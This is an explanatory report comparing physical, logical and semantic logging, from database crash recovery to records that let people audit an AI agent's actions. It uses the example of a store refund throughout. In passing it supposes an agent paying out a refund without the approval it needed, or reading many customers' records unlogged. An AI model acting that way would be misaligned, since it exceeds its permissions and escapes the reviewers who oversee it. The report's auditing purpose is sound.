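# Physical, logical and semantic levels of logging, from database recovery logs to records of AI agents' actions

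## What a change log is for

A change log is an append-only file, which means that a system adds an entry at the end whenever it changes something and leaves earlier entries as they are. Database systems have long kept such logs to recover after a crash. Developers of AI agents now keep them too, largely so that people can find out what an agent did.

In both cases somebody has to decide how to describe a change. An entry, or *log record*, can hold the changed bytes, the changed table rows, the operation that changed them, or the reason for the operation. *Physical* logging records the stored bytes, *logical* logging records the operation with its arguments, and *semantic* logging records the reason, meaning what somebody wanted the change to achieve.

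For example, an online shop might let an AI agent handle support requests. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for order 7714, so the agent calls the shop's refund tool to refund the duplicate charge of 25 dollars. The tool raises her store credit from 40 to 65 dollars, adds a row to a table of refunds and sends her an email. Before the agent closes the case, an unrelated loyalty program adds 10 dollars to the same credit, bringing it to 75 dollars.

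### Databases and the write-ahead rule

The shop keeps credits and refunds in a database, a collection of tables. Each table consists of rows with the same structure. Here each customer has one row, which includes their store credit. The database stores rows on disk in *pages*, which are blocks of equal size. The *Glossary* of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, defines a page as the basic structure for storing such data. To change a row, the system reads its page into memory, changes it there and writes it back some time later. Until then, memory holds 65 and the disk still holds 40, so a power failure would erase the newer value.

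The refund also changes two tables, and making only one of the changes is worse than making neither. Databases therefore group commands into transactions. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defined a transaction as a transformation of state that is atomic (all of it happens or nothing does), durable (its effects survive failures) and consistent (the transformation is a correct one). A transaction ends either in a *commit*, which makes its changes permanent and visible to others, or in a *rollback*, which undoes them all.

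The log makes both endings possible. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method in which every log record receives a higher number than the one before. A record can have a *redo* part, which contains what the system needs to apply the change again, and an *undo* part, which contains what it needs to reverse the change. Either part can be physical, with the value just before the change (the *before image*) or just after it (the *after image*), or it can describe an operation, such as "add 5 to field 3 of record 15".

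The log helps only if its records reach the disk in time. Under the *write-ahead rule*, as Mohan and colleagues state it, the system may not write an updated page over its old version until at least the undo parts of the records for that page are on stable storage, meaning storage that stays intact through a system failure. They also say a transaction may not finish committing until the redo parts of all its records are on stable storage.

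Suppose the power fails during the refund, before the loyalty program has done anything. If the page with 65 has reached the disk but the transaction has not committed, the system has to restore 40, and the undo part of the log record may be the only place where that value is still stored. If the transaction has committed but the page has not reached the disk, the disk still holds 40 and the redo part supplies the missing change. To enforce the rule, the system stores in every page the number of the latest log record describing an update to it. Before writing the page to disk, the system can check whether the log on disk already extends to that record.

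A database can take back a credit but not an email that has reached somebody's inbox. In an interview with the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile as examples of actions that nobody can undo. One can only compensate for such "real actions" with a further action. The shop, for example, would send a second email correcting the first.

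The word "log" can refer to two kinds of record. PostgreSQL has both a write-ahead log, whose records hold enough information to repeat a change, and *log files*, whose readable lines about events such as failed logins may not. An agent's "log" can be either kind.

### Agents, tools and environments

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), a system that takes in text and generates text. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, calls the model to determine the next action, carries out that action and looks at the result. In the shop, the first observation is the complaint and a later one is the reply from the refund tool. The action is typically a *tool call*, a request to run a named function with given arguments, though some agents write and run code instead. The *environment* is everything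 the actions can reach, which here includes the database and the email service.

A database system makes all the changes to its pages itself and has a defined way to reverse them. Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta point out that an agent's actions, by contrast, can be arbitrary code with no predefined undo, and that they take effect in outside services that nobody can stop and roll back together. The researchers still borrow the write-ahead rule by requiring their agent to append an intended command to a durable log before executing it. After a crash, the log shows what the agent was about to do, but not how far it got. The recovering agent has to examine the environment to find that out before it can finish the job or issue actions that compensate for it.

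### One refund, five records

The same refund could produce any of these records. The page and byte numbers are invented, and the byte values are the hexadecimal forms of 40 and 65.

| Level | What the log record holds |
|---|---|
| Bytes | Page 12, byte 96: before 28, after 41 |
| Row | Customer's row: credit 40 before, 65 after |
| Operation | Add 25 to the customer's credit |
| Tool call | refund(order=7714, amount=25) |
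| Purpose | "Return the duplicate charge on order 7714" |

The entries differ in how much they cover. The first three describe only the change to the credit, so the new row in the refunds table needs its own record at each of those levels. The single tool call caused both database changes and the email.

For an agent, a developer can also compare the environment before and after the whole task and record the difference, called the *state delta*. Here the credit would differ by 35 dollars, which includes the 10 dollars the loyalty program added during the task.

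### Four kinds of replay

People use logs for replay and verification. In *replay*, a program works through the records to restore a state or repeat a behavior. In *verification*, someone compares the records with something else, such as the current contents of the database or the original instruction. A record can be useful for one purpose and useless for the other. For example, if a faulty refund tool answered "success" without moving any money, the recorded answer could still be used to replay the agent's run, but a reviewer checking whether the customer has her 25 dollars would have to look at the credit.

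*BarQL* (2013), a paper on a language for describing updates, gives replay a simple mathematical form. The log is a numbered sequence of changes M₁, …, Mₙ, and applying them in order to a starting state v₀ gives the states v₁, …, vₙ. If the credit starts at v₀ = 40, M₁ is "add 25" and M₂ is "add 10", then v₁ = 65 and v₂ = M₂(M₁(v₀)) = 75. A client that lost its connection after M₁ can catch up by applying M₂ alone. This relies on each change working the same way on replay as it did originally. Addition does, but a call to a language model may not, so "replay" has come to mean several quite different procedures in work on agents.

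*Restoration* puts recorded values back without running any operation. A word processor's undo command, for example, uses a journal of old values, as Gray explained to Dr. Dobb's. To restore the result of the refund, a system writes 65 into the credit field without running the refund tool or emailing the customer. Writing 65 again leaves the field unchanged, so the step is *idempotent*, meaning that applying it several times has the same effect as applying it once.

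*Re-execution* runs the recorded operation again on the live system. "Add 25" turns 40 into 65, but it turns 65 into 90, so the system needs the right starting point and has to run each operation exactly once. *S-Store* (2015) describes a database for streams of data. In its strict recovery mode, the database starts from a saved snapshot and runs the logged transactions again. Triggers normally start some of those transactions automatically, but the log already contains them, so S-Store switches the triggers off during replay to avoid running the same transaction twice.

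Tool calls can also be re-executed. *Good to Go* (2026) presents an engine for periodic tasks that records an agent's tool calls once, extracts the variable parts, and reruns the calls on later occasions with live values and without the language model. This is a sensible way to save money on a routine job, but rerunning the refund of order 7714 would pay the customer another 25 dollars.

*Playback* feeds a program its recorded responses without contacting the model or the outside world. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) built a tool that does this whenever the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses between branches. They tested it on six incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order's identifier (for example, $7,714 for order 7714). Playback made no model calls and produced the same run 20 times out of 20. The incidents themselves used a simulated model, so the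 result confirms that the mechanism works, but not how well it would capture a run with a real model.

Playback is only as good as the recording. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), on debugging systems of several agents, lists the conditions for a faithful one:

- the task, starting state, code and configuration stay fixed;
- the program behaves deterministically between the recorded responses;
- the recording contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state;
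- the replaying program checks the position and content of each request before it returns the recorded answer.

The third condition is easy to miss. In Chronicle, developers mark which calls to record, and Chawla and Koul warn that an unmarked call runs live during replay. If the shop's developers forgot to mark the refund tool, replaying the incident would issue a real refund.

Developers can also deliberately combine playback with re-execution. For example, Chronicle can replay the model's recorded request for a refund and run a new version of the refund tool on it, to see whether an added safety check blocks the payment. For tools that can do damage, the Chronicle paper recommends running the live part in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes have no outside effect.

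A *re-run* gives the agent the same request again and lets it choose its actions anew. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on a recorder for agent runs, calls this "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Some measurements in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) support this view. They come from three runs of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, on each of 50 synthetic financial data problems. The recorded decision was the same in all three runs on 84% of the problems, but the sequence of tools was the same on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool for escalating the problem to a human only in the first.

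The 84% may be too high, because the test program filled in "quarantine" when it could not find a valid decision in the output, and the surviving records do not show which decisions were filled in this way. Either way, a re-run that ends in the right refund is weak evidence that the original run took the same steps.

### What a reviewer wants to know

Somebody who checks the agent's work afterwards, whether a manager at the shop or an outside auditor, has four questions:

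1. What did the agent do?
2. What changed?
3. Is that everything?
4. Is it what the shop asked for?

The agent took one action, calling the refund tool for order 7714 and 25 dollars. The changes in the environment can differ from the agent's actions, because a call can fail and change nothing, and something can change without the agent touching it. The credit rose by 35 dollars while the case was open, and a reviewer who attributes the whole increase to the agent will wrongly conclude that it refunded too much.

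Completeness is harder to establish, because the reviewer needs grounds for believing that something did not happen. One refund call in the log does not rule out a second refund through an unrecorded channel. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that agent logs generally cover local activity in detail but capture interactions between agents and other components less consistently, so even a long log can have gaps where one system hands over to another.

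Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists similar questions, including whether anyone can trust the record. That bears on all of these four questions, because a log that somebody can edit without leaving a trace could lead to a false answer to any of them.

To answer the fourth question, the reviewer needs both the instruction and the record of what happened. The shop wanted the agent to return a duplicate charge. If the customer was mistaken and the shop had charged her only once, the refund was wrong even though the agent called the right tool, the credit rose by the right amount, and nothing else happened. The refund was also wrong if the agent needed approval to pay out 25 dollars and didn't have it. Wang and colleagues found that logs commonly retain inputs, outputs and execution context, but less often retain the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under.

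## Physical logging of bytes and page images

The most literal record of the refund shows only that byte 96 of page 12 changed from hexadecimal 28 to 41, with no mention of a customer, an order or a refund. Much of the vocabulary for such records comes from Haerder and Reuter's 1983 paper *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, which sorted log records by two distinctions.

One is the distinction between physical and logical logging. The other is between a *state* of the data, either before or after the change, and the *transition* from one state to the other. Crossing the two gives a table with four cells:

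- Physical records of a state are before images and after images.
- Physical records of a transition are exclusive-or differences, which mark the bits that changed.
- Logical records of a transition are data-manipulation statements, meaning commands such as "insert", "update" and "delete" with their arguments.
- The cell for logical records of a state contains only a dash.

The row record of the refund, with a credit of 40 before and 65 after, could arguably go in either column. It seems to fit the empty cell because it gives values without mentioning pages or bytes. Haerder and Reuter, however, treat such records in System R, an IBM research database, as transitions. They take each record to stand for the same unwritten operation, which changes a given row from its old value to its new one. They concede that their two distinctions are not fully independent.

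### Images and differences

The most basic method copies a whole page to the log whenever something on it changes, once before the change (the before image, for undo) and once after (the after image, for redo). If one transaction changes the same page several times, the log needs only the first before image and the last after image. With PostgreSQL's typical page size of 8,192 bytes, the refund would add 16,384 bytes to the log for a one-byte change. Logging only the changed entry and its address, as the record for byte 96 does, can save most of that space.

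An exclusive-or difference compares two strings of bits position by position and has a 1 wherever they differ:

| | Hexadecimal | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Old credit, 40 | 28 | 0010 1000 |
| New credit, 65 | 41 | 0100 0001 |
| Difference | 69 | 0110 1001 |

To apply the difference, the system flips the marked bits. This turns 28 into 41 and 41 back into 28, so one record can serve for both redo and undo. The difference for the whole page is 8,191 zero bytes and one 69, and ordinary compression shrinks the zeros to almost nothing.

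The logged difference, 69, is hexadecimal for 105 and does not represent an amount of money. A deduction that lowered the credit from 65 to 40 would leave the same 69 in the log. To work out what happened to the credit, a reader of the log also needs the page from before or after the change.

Differences also combine in any order. When the loyalty program raises the credit from 65 to 75 (hexadecimal 4B), the difference is hexadecimal 0A. The exclusive-or of hexadecimal 69 and 0A is 63, and applying that difference to the original credit of 40 gives 75 in one step.

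If the power fails a second time, during recovery, the system has to start recovery again without knowing how far it got. Writing an after image again is harmless because the operation is idempotent, but applying the difference 69 twice cancels the refund. A system that logs differences therefore has to check whether each page already contains the change, for example by using the record number stored in the page.

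Neither form can undo one change and keep the later ones. Suppose the shop wants to reverse the refund after the loyalty program has added its 10 dollars. Subtracting 25 from 75 would give the correct credit of 50. Writing back the before image gives 40, which also removes the loyalty credit, and applying 69 to 75 gives 34, which is meaningless as a balance.

When a log stores whole-page images, the problem affects every customer whose row is on the page. According to Haerder and Reuter, a database that logs pages must therefore not lock anything smaller than a page. Otherwise a second transaction could change the page while the first might still need the page's before image to undo its own changes. Once a transaction has committed, they allow only another transaction to counteract it.

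### What each method costs

Haerder and Reuter compared the methods by cost, which they measured mainly in disk reads and writes:

| What the system logs | Cost in normal running | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Images of whole pages | High | Low |
| Exclusive-or differences of pages | Medium | Low |
| Images of changed entries only | Low | Low |
| Data-manipulation statements | Very low | Medium |

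These estimates are very rough, as the paper acknowledges, and are for 1983 hardware. Statements take the least space, but the database has to process some of them again during recovery.

How much each column matters depends on how often failures occur. Haerder and Reuter assumed that 10 to 100 transactions fail per minute, that the system crashes several times a week, and that a disk fails at most once or twice a year. Since crashes are rare compared with ordinary transactions, they advised designers to keep the overhead of normal operation low, provided that the work needed for recovery has a fixed limit.

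Databases still write images of whole pages, which look like the worst choice in the table by that standard, because of the state a crash can leave the disk in. Most commercial systems of the time wrote a changed page over its old version, so after a crash the disk could hold some pages from before a transaction and some from after it. Haerder and Reuter call this state "chaotic" and conclude that it makes physical logging mandatory. For example, inserting a row can change an index and a table of free space as well as the row's own page. Rerunning the insertion only works if all of these pages match, whereas copying an image to the disk works whatever the page contained.

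A database can avoid being left half-updated after a crash by writing changed pages to new places on the disk and then switching to all of them at once. The switch is one small update that a crash cannot leave half done, and the old version stays intact until then. This adds work during normal operation, which Haerder and Reuter wanted to reduce.

### Before images in Informix

Informix, a commercial database from IBM, keeps page images in a separate log. IBM's *Physical logging, checkpoints, and fast recovery* defines this physical log as a set of disk pages that hold unmodified copies of the pages the server is going to change. According to IBM's *Details of Physical Logging*, the server reads a page into memory, copies it unchanged to a buffer for the physical log, and then applies the change. It writes the buffer to the log on disk before it writes the changed page to disk. At the next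 *checkpoint*, the server updates the pages on disk to match those in memory and empties the physical log.

Informix also has a *logical log*, which IBM says is named for its records, which represent logical units of transactions. According to a glossary from Aubit4GL, an open-source project based on Informix's programming language, this log holds images of rows before and after they changed. In this report's terms, it is therefore a row-level log rather than a log of operations.

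After a crash the server needs both logs. HCL's *Fast recovery after a checkpoint*, from the manual of a database descended from Informix, lists four steps:

1. The server uses the physical log to return all pages on disk to their condition at the last checkpoint.
2. It finds the record of that checkpoint in the logical log.
3. It applies all later records in the logical log.
4. It rolls back the transactions that had not committed.

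Suppose the last checkpoint came when the credit was 40, and the power fails after both the refund and the loyalty program have committed. The page on disk may now hold 40, 65 or 75, and the server does not need to check which. It overwrites the page with the image containing 40, then uses the row records to bring the credit to 65 and then to 75.

Only the first image of a page after a checkpoint is useful for this. HCL explains that if memory is short, a page can be written to disk and read back several times between checkpoints. The server logs a new image each time the page is read back, but recovery restores only the first, since the later ones already contain newer changes. If the page stays in memory, the server logs it just once, so the physical log contains the page with 40 but not with 65 or 75.

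### Page images in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL has a single write-ahead log and adds page images to it only at certain points, to protect against *torn pages*. PostgreSQL's *Reliability* explains that the system typically writes 8,192 bytes at a time, while disks commonly use 512-byte sectors. A page therefore takes up 16 sectors, and a power failure during a write can leave some sectors with new contents and others with old.

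PostgreSQL's ordinary log records cannot repair a torn page. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Full page writes* explains that these records identify a page but describe the change within it as an operation, such as "delete tuple 7", where a tuple is a row. To find row 7, the system has to consult a table inside the page, which may be damaged if the page is torn. An exclusive-or difference would not repair the page either, because it would turn the new sectors into old ones and the old sectors into new ones, leaving the page still torn.

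PostgreSQL therefore logs the entire page the first time it changes after a checkpoint. Until the next checkpoint, it logs further changes to that page as ordinary records, which are usually 10 to 100 times smaller. Recovery starts from the last checkpoint, so the first record for any page is a complete image. The system loads that image without reading the page on disk, then applies the later records.

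The write-ahead rule ensures that one good copy of the page always exists, because the system must write the page's image to the log on disk before it starts to write the page itself. If the power fails during the page write, recovery can restore the page from the image in the log. If the power fails during the log write, the page on disk is still undamaged, and recovery ends at the incomplete log record, which does not match its checksum, a number computed from the record's contents.

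Informix saves the page as it was at the checkpoint, while PostgreSQL saves it with the first change already included, because the image takes the place of that change's record. If the refund were the first change to page 12 after a checkpoint, Informix would save the page with 40 and PostgreSQL would save it with 65.

According to the PostgreSQL wiki, page images on a busy system cause a burst of log writing after every checkpoint, and throughput usually drops, producing a wave pattern in long benchmarks. The images also add work during recovery, because the system replays every change since the last checkpoint, even for pages that were already safely on disk.

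Administrators can reduce the volume by compressing the images or spacing checkpoints further apart. They can also turn off the images, which are on by default, but PostgreSQL's *Write Ahead Log* warns that this can cause unrecoverable or silent corruption after a crash. Turning them off is reasonable only on storage that prevents partial writes itself, such as the ZFS file system.

Other databases handle torn pages differently. According to the wiki, MySQL copies a changed page to a separate file before every write to its proper place, not just before the first write after a checkpoint. Transactional Blog's *Torn Write Detection and Protection* describes how Microsoft's SQL Server can keep a small counter in every sector and increase it on each write. If the counters on a page differ, the page is torn. This only detects the damage, so an administrator still has to restore the page.

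### What a reviewer can do with the bytes

The main advantage of physical records for a reviewer is exact restoration. With an after image of page 12, the reviewer can restore every byte of the page to its value just after the refund without running the refund tool, the language model or the database code that interprets rows, so a bug in any of these cannot affect the result.

The reviewer has to trust that nobody has altered the image. PostgreSQL protects each log record with a checksum, which is good at catching damage from faulty hardware but would not reveal an edit by someone who also recomputed the checksum.

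PostgreSQL can restore a whole database to a chosen moment, using a backup copy and an unbroken archive of the log since that backup. This is called *point-in-time recovery*. A reviewer could use it to see the customer's credit just before and just after the refund. Snapshots of an agent's workspace offer something similar for files.

The shop has to set up such an archive in advance. Informix reuses its physical log after each checkpoint. PostgreSQL also recycles old log files, and by default it makes a checkpoint at least every five minutes. Both systems keep these records to recover from a crash, so the records may be gone by the time a manager asks about a refund a week later.

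Even a complete archive shows mostly what changed. A page image combines everybody's changes to the page. If one image shows a credit of 40 dollars and the next shows 75, the reviewer cannot tell a refund of 25 plus a loyalty bonus of 10 from a single payment of 35. The reviewer may be able to use a transaction number attached to the record to find the program that made the change, but may not be able to trace it much further if the shop's agents and other programs share one database account. The bytes would also be the same whether the agent was refunding a duplicate charge, making a goodwill gesture or helping somebody steal.

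Some actions leave no physical record. IBM notes that in Informix, operations that do not update anything generate no before images. An agent could read the details of a thousand customers, which is perhaps more serious than a mistaken refund, and add nothing to the physical log. The email to the customer is also missing from the log, because sending it changed no page in the database.

### Many changed bytes and no changed fact

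Databases also rearrange their own pages. Suppose somebody deletes a 64-byte row near the start of page 12, and a maintenance program later closes the gap by moving all the following rows forward. The customer's credit is still 65, but it is now at byte 32 instead of byte 96. The page images from before and after the maintenance may differ in thousands of bytes, although no customer's credit has changed. The refund changed a single byte and cost the shop 25 dollars, so the number of changed bytes is a poor guide to what a reviewer should examine.

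PostgreSQL 19, released in November (PostgreSQL 2026), added a command that rearranges an entire table. The command reclaims the space taken up by dead rows, which are old row versions that updates and deletions leave behind (PostgreSQL, *REPACK*). In the simpler of its two modes, the system copies the rows to a new file, swaps that file for the old one and drops the old one, according to a comment in PostgreSQL's *repack.c*.

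In *PostgreSQL 19 Released*, the how-to site TecAdmin ran the command on a table with half its rows deleted. The table shrank from 7,504 to 3,144 kilobytes, or from 938 pages to 393 at 8 kilobytes per page. The system wrote all 393 pages anew, although the data in the remaining rows had not changed.

Rewriting a table during this kind of maintenance can also change the physical addresses of its rows (Fujii, 2026, *doc: Update REPACK-related table rewrite documentation*). Afterwards, byte 96 of page 12 may belong to a different customer. Recovery still works because the system applies the records in their original order. But a reviewer who uses last week's record to look up page 12 in today's table may see the wrong person's credit.

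PostgreSQL can log a whole page even when no user data has changed. Its pages contain *hint bits*, flags that save the system from repeatedly looking up whether a transaction committed. When data pages have checksums, which is the default, PostgreSQL always logs changes to these flags. If such a change is the first to a page since the last checkpoint, PostgreSQL writes all 8,192 bytes of the page to the log.

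To find which rows changed in a rearranged page, the reviewer has to decode both versions of the page into rows and match the rows regardless of position. This requires complete pages, because a list of changed bytes omits the unchanged bytes around them. It also requires a program that understands the page format. The reviewer can restore a page without trusting the database's code, but to read it they have to trust that code or write their own.

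Comparing the rows is worthwhile because someone could use a rearrangement to hide a change. If somebody altered one byte of their own credit while maintenance was moving thousands of others, the alteration would not stand out among the changed bytes, but it would be the only difference between the rows before and after.

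## Logical logging of operations, statements and rows

When maintenance moves the customer's credit from byte 96 to byte 32, a record that refers to byte 96 no longer points to her credit. The logical record "add 25 to the customer's credit" still works, because it describes the operation and the database finds the row. However, recovery has to repeat the operation and get the same result as before, which is not guaranteed.

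### Two conditions for re-execution

Re-executing an operation reproduces the original result if the operation starts from the same consistent state as before and is *deterministic*, meaning that the same starting state and arguments always lead to the same result.

A crash can easily break the condition on the starting state. Suppose the loyalty program uses one statement to add 10 dollars to the credit of every gold member. The shop has two gold members, whose rows are on pages 12 and 30, and the power fails after page 12 has reached the disk but before page 30 has.

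| | Credit on page 12 | Credit on page 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 65 | 20 |
| On disk after the crash | 75 | 20 |
| After running the statement again | 85 | 30 |
| Correct result | 75 | 30 |

Running the statement again overpays one customer, and skipping it underpays the other. The log record does not identify pages, so the system cannot use it to repeat only half of the operation.

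Damage to an index can be worse. When an index page is full, the database moves half its entries to a new page. If only the shortened old page reaches the disk, the moved entries are missing. A rerun refund operation that first searches the index for earlier refunds of order 7714 might then find none and pay again.

The starting state does not have to match byte for byte. The rows can be on different pages or on a different server, as long as the tables contain the same data and their indexes are intact.

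Replaying an operation that is not deterministic can give a different result even from a perfect starting state. Magalhaes, Monteiro and Brayner (2021), in *Main Memory Database Recovery*, give date() and time() as examples of functions that cause this problem. If the refund procedure sets the credit to expire "30 days from today", and the shop replays Monday's refund on Friday, the customer gets four extra days.

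Random numbers cause the same problem. Suppose an operation adds a random bonus of 1 to 10 dollars to a customer's credit of 65 dollars. The bonus is 3, and the customer then spends all 68 dollars. If the bonus comes out as 1 on replay, her credit is only 66 dollars and the purchase fails. A single wrong value can therefore change the outcome of later operations, even deterministic ones.

The usual remedy is to choose the uncertain value once and log it. If the program chooses the bonus before it calls the operation, the log record becomes "add 3", which gives the same result every time. Playback of an agent's run uses the same method when it supplies the model's recorded response.

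### Why a logical record can hold values

System R's log records contained a tuple identifier, which names a row, and the row's old and new values. An insertion has no old value, and a deletion has no new one.

Haerder and Reuter nevertheless classed these records as logical. This makes practical sense because a record gives the row's values but not all the changes needed in storage. To redo the change, the system has to find the row, make room if the new value is longer, and update any index that contains the changed value. System R did not log its index changes, so recovery had to recreate them by running the ordinary update code.

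That code works only on pages that are consistent with each other. System R ensured this at each checkpoint by switching to all its changed pages at once.

Logging row values, however, avoids most problems with determinism. The record of the refund contains 65, so it doesn't matter whether that value came from an addition, a clock or a random number generator.

| Record of the refund | Do the pages have to fit together? | Does the credit have to be 40 at the start? | Does the operation have to be deterministic? |
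|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the page | No | No | No |
| Old and new value of the row | Yes | No, but the row has to exist | No |
| "Add 25" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So a "logical" log can be either a row-level log, which stores results, or an operation log, which stores instructions. Most of the engineering choices below are between these two rather different kinds of record.

### Command logging

The most compact kind of operation log stores a whole transaction as one command. *Recovery Algorithms for In-memory OLTP Databases* (Malviya, 2012) describes this method, called *command logging*, in VoltDB, a database that keeps all its data in main memory. Applications register their transactions in advance as *stored procedures*, programs that run inside the database, and then call them by name.

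Each log record contains the procedure's name and parameters, plus a short header. The shop's record would be refund(7714, 25), much like the agent's tool call. That one record covers both the higher credit and the new row in the refunds table.

VoltDB regularly saves a snapshot that contains only the effects of committed transactions. While a background program writes the snapshot, the database keeps the old version of any row that a transaction changes, so work can continue. After a crash, VoltDB loads the latest snapshot, rebuilds the indexes and reruns all later commands in their original order.

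The order of transactions matters because one transaction can read what another has written. VoltDB divides the data into partitions and runs the transactions on each partition one at a time. Before running a transaction that involves several partitions, the servers agree on its place in a global order.

Other databases run transactions concurrently, which makes their order harder to define. Malviya argues that command logging would still work under strict two-phase locking, where transactions keep their locks until they end. The system could then replay the commands in the order the transactions committed.

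This fails under serializable snapshot isolation, a method that lets each transaction work on a snapshot of the data. Suppose a bonus program reads the customer's credit of 40 dollars and calculates a 10% bonus of 4 dollars. Before it commits, the refund raises the credit to 65 dollars and commits. The bonus program then writes the 4 dollars to a separate table and commits. The result is valid because running the bonus program first and the refund second would have produced the same data. But the refund committed first, so replay in commit order would calculate the bonus from 65 dollars and award 6.50.

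The method depends on determinism, although Malviya does not list it as a separate requirement. Running the procedures in the right order reproduces the data only if each procedure computes the same result again. The code also has to be the same, but a command record identifies the procedure only by name. If the shop fixes a bug in the refund procedure, replaying last week's refunds with the new code could produce different credits. The shop has to keep the old code or take a new snapshot whenever the code changes.

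### What command logging gains and loses

Malviya compared command logging with a version of ARIES adapted to main memory. VoltDB does not organize its tables in disk pages, so the adapted records identify each row by its table and *primary key*, a value unique to the row, and give the new values of the changed columns. The comparison is therefore between command logging and row-level logging, although Malviya calls the latter ARIES.

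He considered identifying rows by their memory addresses but rejected the idea because the addresses would not stay valid. VoltDB periodically compacts its tables and may load them at different addresses after a restart.

The tests used two benchmarks. In Voter, which simulates voting by phone, each transaction inserts one row. TPC-C simulates a business that processes orders, and its transactions can change many rows.

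| | Voter | TPC-C |
|---|---|---|
| Data logged per transaction | 55 bytes for commands, 81 for rows | About 10 times as much for rows |
| Throughput in normal running | About 1.2 times higher with commands | About 1.5 times higher with commands |
| Speed of replay | About 5 times higher with rows | About 1.5 times higher with rows |

Command logging was almost as fast as running with no log at all. To test whether row logging was slower simply because it wrote more bytes, Malviya cut the row log to 50 or 100 bytes per transaction, which made it useless for recovery but about as small as the command log. Throughput rose only slightly, so most of the difference in speed between the two methods seems to have come from the processor time spent building a record for every changed row.

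Recovery is slower with command logging. On Voter, the command log replayed at about 100,000 transactions per second, roughly the fastest the system could run them originally. A server that had run at full speed for an hour since its last snapshot would therefore need about another hour to catch up, compared with something like 10 to 15 minutes with a row-level log.

These results depend on short transactions. When Malviya added one millisecond of computation to each Voter transaction, the throughput of row logging came within 5% of that of command logging. At ten milliseconds, the gap was about 1%. Replaying the command log became orders of magnitude slower because the system had to repeat the added computation, while the row log already contained the results.

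Malviya recommends command logging for systems that process many thousands of short transactions per second. He argues that crashes are rare, perhaps once a week or less, and that a second server with a copy of the data can take over during recovery. The measurements fit Haerder and Reuter's much older estimates for logging statements.

A reviewer cannot tell from a command record alone whether the command succeeded. VoltDB logs a command before running it, so if the procedure rejects the refund and rolls back, the record stays in the log. During replay, the procedure runs and rejects the refund again. The record refund(7714, 25) is therefore good evidence that a program requested a refund, but not that the customer received one. To find out, the reviewer has to load a snapshot and run every relevant command up to and including the refund, or look at some other record.

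### Mixing commands and row values

Command logging becomes more awkward when many servers share the data. *Adaptive Logging* (Yao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with four transactions, each of which doubles one value and stores the result in another. The version below uses invented starting values: A is 1, C is 2, D is 5, and B and G are 0.

| Transaction | Command record | Row record |
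|---|---|---|
| t1 | double A into B | B: 0 before, 2 after |
| t2 | double C into G | G: 0 before, 4 after |
| t3 | double D into B | B: 2 before, 10 after |
| t4 | double G into D | D: 5 before, 8 after |

If recovery ran t4 before t3, D would already be 8 and B would end up as 16 instead of 10. The servers therefore must coordinate while replaying commands, even if each stores only some of the values. With row records, a server can restore its own values without waiting for the others. It only has to apply the two records for B in the right order.

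In ordinary command logging, when one server fails, all of them must return to the last snapshot and replay everything since. Yao and colleagues reduced this work in H-Store, the research system on which VoltDB is based, by logging a *footprint* for each transaction, which lists the rows it read or changed. During recovery, the system can use the footprints to work out which transactions depended on which others, rerun only those that matter to the failed server, and run independent ones at the same time.

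Long chains of dependent transactions still delay recovery, and *adaptive logging* shortens these chains by storing row values for selected transactions. If the log contains the value 4 that t2 wrote into G, recovery can rerun t4 without rerunning t2. In a larger example with seven transactions, recovering one server requires rerunning five. If the log contains row values for two well-chosen transactions, recovery has to process only three, including those two.

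The system has to decide what to log while transactions are running, before the later transactions that depend on them have arrived. It estimates these dependencies from how often earlier transactions used the same data, and it stops writing extra row values when it reaches a limit set by the administrator.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on TPC-C with eight servers. They stopped one server after each had processed at least 30,000 transactions. When 25% of transactions involved several servers, the number that recovery had to process again was:

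| What the system logged | Transactions processed again |
|---|---|
| Commands only | 240,197 |
| Commands and footprints | 57,026 |
| The same, with row values for 40% of multi-server transactions | 50,465 |
| The same, with row values for all multi-server transactions | 35,617 |

Adaptive logging recovered up to ten times as fast as plain command logging, though full row-level logging was the fastest. During normal operation, adaptive logging had about 1.4 times the throughput of row-level logging as long as fewer than 30% of transactions involved several servers. When no transactions involved several servers, plain command logging recovered about as quickly as the other methods, so its slow recovery came mostly from coordination between servers.

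The best choice also depended on how often servers failed. Over three-hour runs, row logging did best when a server failed every five minutes, and logging commands with footprints did best when failures were rare. A company with thousands of cheap servers could therefore reasonably choose differently from one with a few reliable servers.

Footprints might also interest a reviewer, although Yao and colleagues designed them for recovery. If an agent's refund transaction read the rows of a thousand other customers, the footprint would list those rows, but a page image or a row-level log would not.

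### Statements and rows in MySQL

VoltDB can rely on re-execution because applications must register their procedures in advance. MySQL, another widely used open-source database, accepts almost any command in SQL, the standard database language. MySQL's developers have gradually moved from logging statements to logging rows.

MySQL uses its *binary log* mainly for *replication*, in which a source server sends its changes to copies of the database on other servers, the *replicas*. According to MySQL's *Binary Logging Formats*, replication originally worked by passing on SQL statements. MySQL's *Replication Formats* describes the three formats now available:

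- In *statement* format, the source logs the SQL statement and each replica executes it.
- In *row* format, which is the default, the source logs how individual rows changed and each replica copies the changes.
- In *mixed* format, the source normally logs statements but switches to rows in particular cases.

The loyalty program's statement could look like this:

`UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 10 WHERE level = 'gold'`

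The statement is 62 characters long no matter how many customers it affects. If the shop has 5,000 gold members, the row format records 5,000 row changes. By default, MySQL logs the complete row before and after an update, so with 64-byte rows the values alone take up 640,000 bytes. MySQL's 8.4 manual lists smaller log files as an advantage of statement-based logging when updates or deletes affect many rows.

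The row format can save the replica work, though. If a statement searches a million orders to change one, a replica that executes the statement has to repeat the search, while a replica that receives the row change only has to update that order.

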